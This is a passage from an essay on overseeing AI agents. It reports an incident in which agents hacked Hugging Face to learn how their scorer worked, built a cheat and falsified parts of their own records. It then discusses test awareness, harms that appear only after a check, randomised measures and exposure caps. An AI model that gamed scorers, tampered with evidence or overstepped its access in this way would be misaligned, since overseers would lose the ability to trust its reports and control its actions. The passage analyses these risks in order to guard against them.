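METR found that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to understand how their scorer worked. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible to complete as instructed, and they looked for another way to pass. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary for the research organisation Redwood Research, within four hours the agents had a cheat that would work on any of the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would also check the records of what they had done and reject the cheat, so they spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI had not included.

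The agents also learned to falsify parts of their own records. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All the cases it found were small tests, although it could have missed more sophisticated ones.

The incident is good evidence that AI agents will study a check and try to tamper with the evidence it relies on, but much weaker evidence that they would deliberately exploit an overseer's deference. Nobody was giving these agents the benefit of the doubt, and they were not patiently building trust. When they reasoned about falsifying records in the cases METR saw, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

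METR's investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed a lie.

Keeping the details of a check secret may both help and hurt. The agents did not know how the scorer worked, which kept them from using their cheat but also led them to attack Hugging Face. An AI that learned how a check worked might not use that knowledge immediately. Bils and colleagues model a spy who delays using secret information to appear ignorant, so that the target acts more openly on its own information.

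A check is also less informative if the AI can recognise that it is being tested, because it could behave well only until the test ends. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% in one training run. The increase does not show that the model behaved well only during tests, or that it intended to exploit anyone's trust. Test recognition is probably a greater concern for pilots and trial runs than for checks on an action's real effects, which the AI cannot improve just by behaving well during a test.

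Overseers can make a check harder to influence by collecting the evidence on a system that the AI cannot change. They can also decide what to measure after the action has begun. Suppose an AI can make a bad delivery schedule look good on three of five possible measures. If the overseers always use the same measure, the AI only has to make the schedule look good on that one. If they choose two of the five at random, they will catch the bad schedule 70% of the time, because there is a 30% chance that both will be measures the AI can manipulate. Random choice would not help if the AI could manipulate all five.

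### Harm that appears after the check

An AI can also pass an honest and accurate check by choosing an action whose harm comes later. Suppose the new delivery schedule saves time by skipping maintenance on the vans. After two days, deliveries are faster and nothing has broken down. Six months later the vans begin to fail, and restoring the old schedule does not repair them.

As with thalidomide, the overseer has underestimated the feedback lag. A deceptive AI has a reason to choose actions with quick benefits and slow harms. The overseer may not know what harm to expect from an unexplained action, so its estimate of how long to wait may be unreliable.

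One remedy is to make every unexplained action expire after a fixed period unless somebody approves it again. If the schedule expired after thirty days, the vans would miss one month of maintenance instead of six. Expiry limits how long the AI can add to the harm, but it does not undo lasting effects such as wear on the vans.

Slow harm also weakens the cap on total exposure. If the firm allowed 500 of exposure every two days and the harm took a year to appear, it could approve about 182 rounds of actions, with a total exposure of about 91,000, before it saw any damage. To keep the total at 500, the firm would have to count each action against the cap for the whole year, which would block most of the actions the rule was meant to allow.

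### The same AI under the three positions

A deceptive AI that can invent convincing reasons is dangerous under all three positions, which differ in what else they allow.

Suppose the AI runs all 1,000 warehouses and has succeeded at 10,000 small tasks. The table shows how much the firm could lose through unexplained actions if the overseer's labels and checks were accurate.

| Position | Unexplained actions allowed | Largest possible loss |
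|---|---|---|
| Refuse whatever nobody understands | None | 0 |
| The rule without a cap | Quick to check and easy to undo | 5,000 within two days |
| The rule with a cap of 500 | The same, in 100 warehouses at a time | 500 within two days |
| Defer on the basis of the record | Any whose risk the record seems to justify | About 100,000 from one action |

The rule's advantage over wider deference depends heavily on accurate labels. If the AI found an action that the overseer expected to lose 5 but that actually lost 1,000, the cap would still allow 100 copies to take it. The firm would then lose 100,000, about as much as under wider deference.

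To cause these losses under wider deference, the AI could behave well until its record justified a large enough risk, and the overseer could not tell this from loyalty. Under the rule, it would have to find a mislabelled action or a faulty check, which people can also look for. The strict overseer avoids this extra risk but gives up every good schedule that nobody can explain, which in this example could gain the firm up to 10,000.
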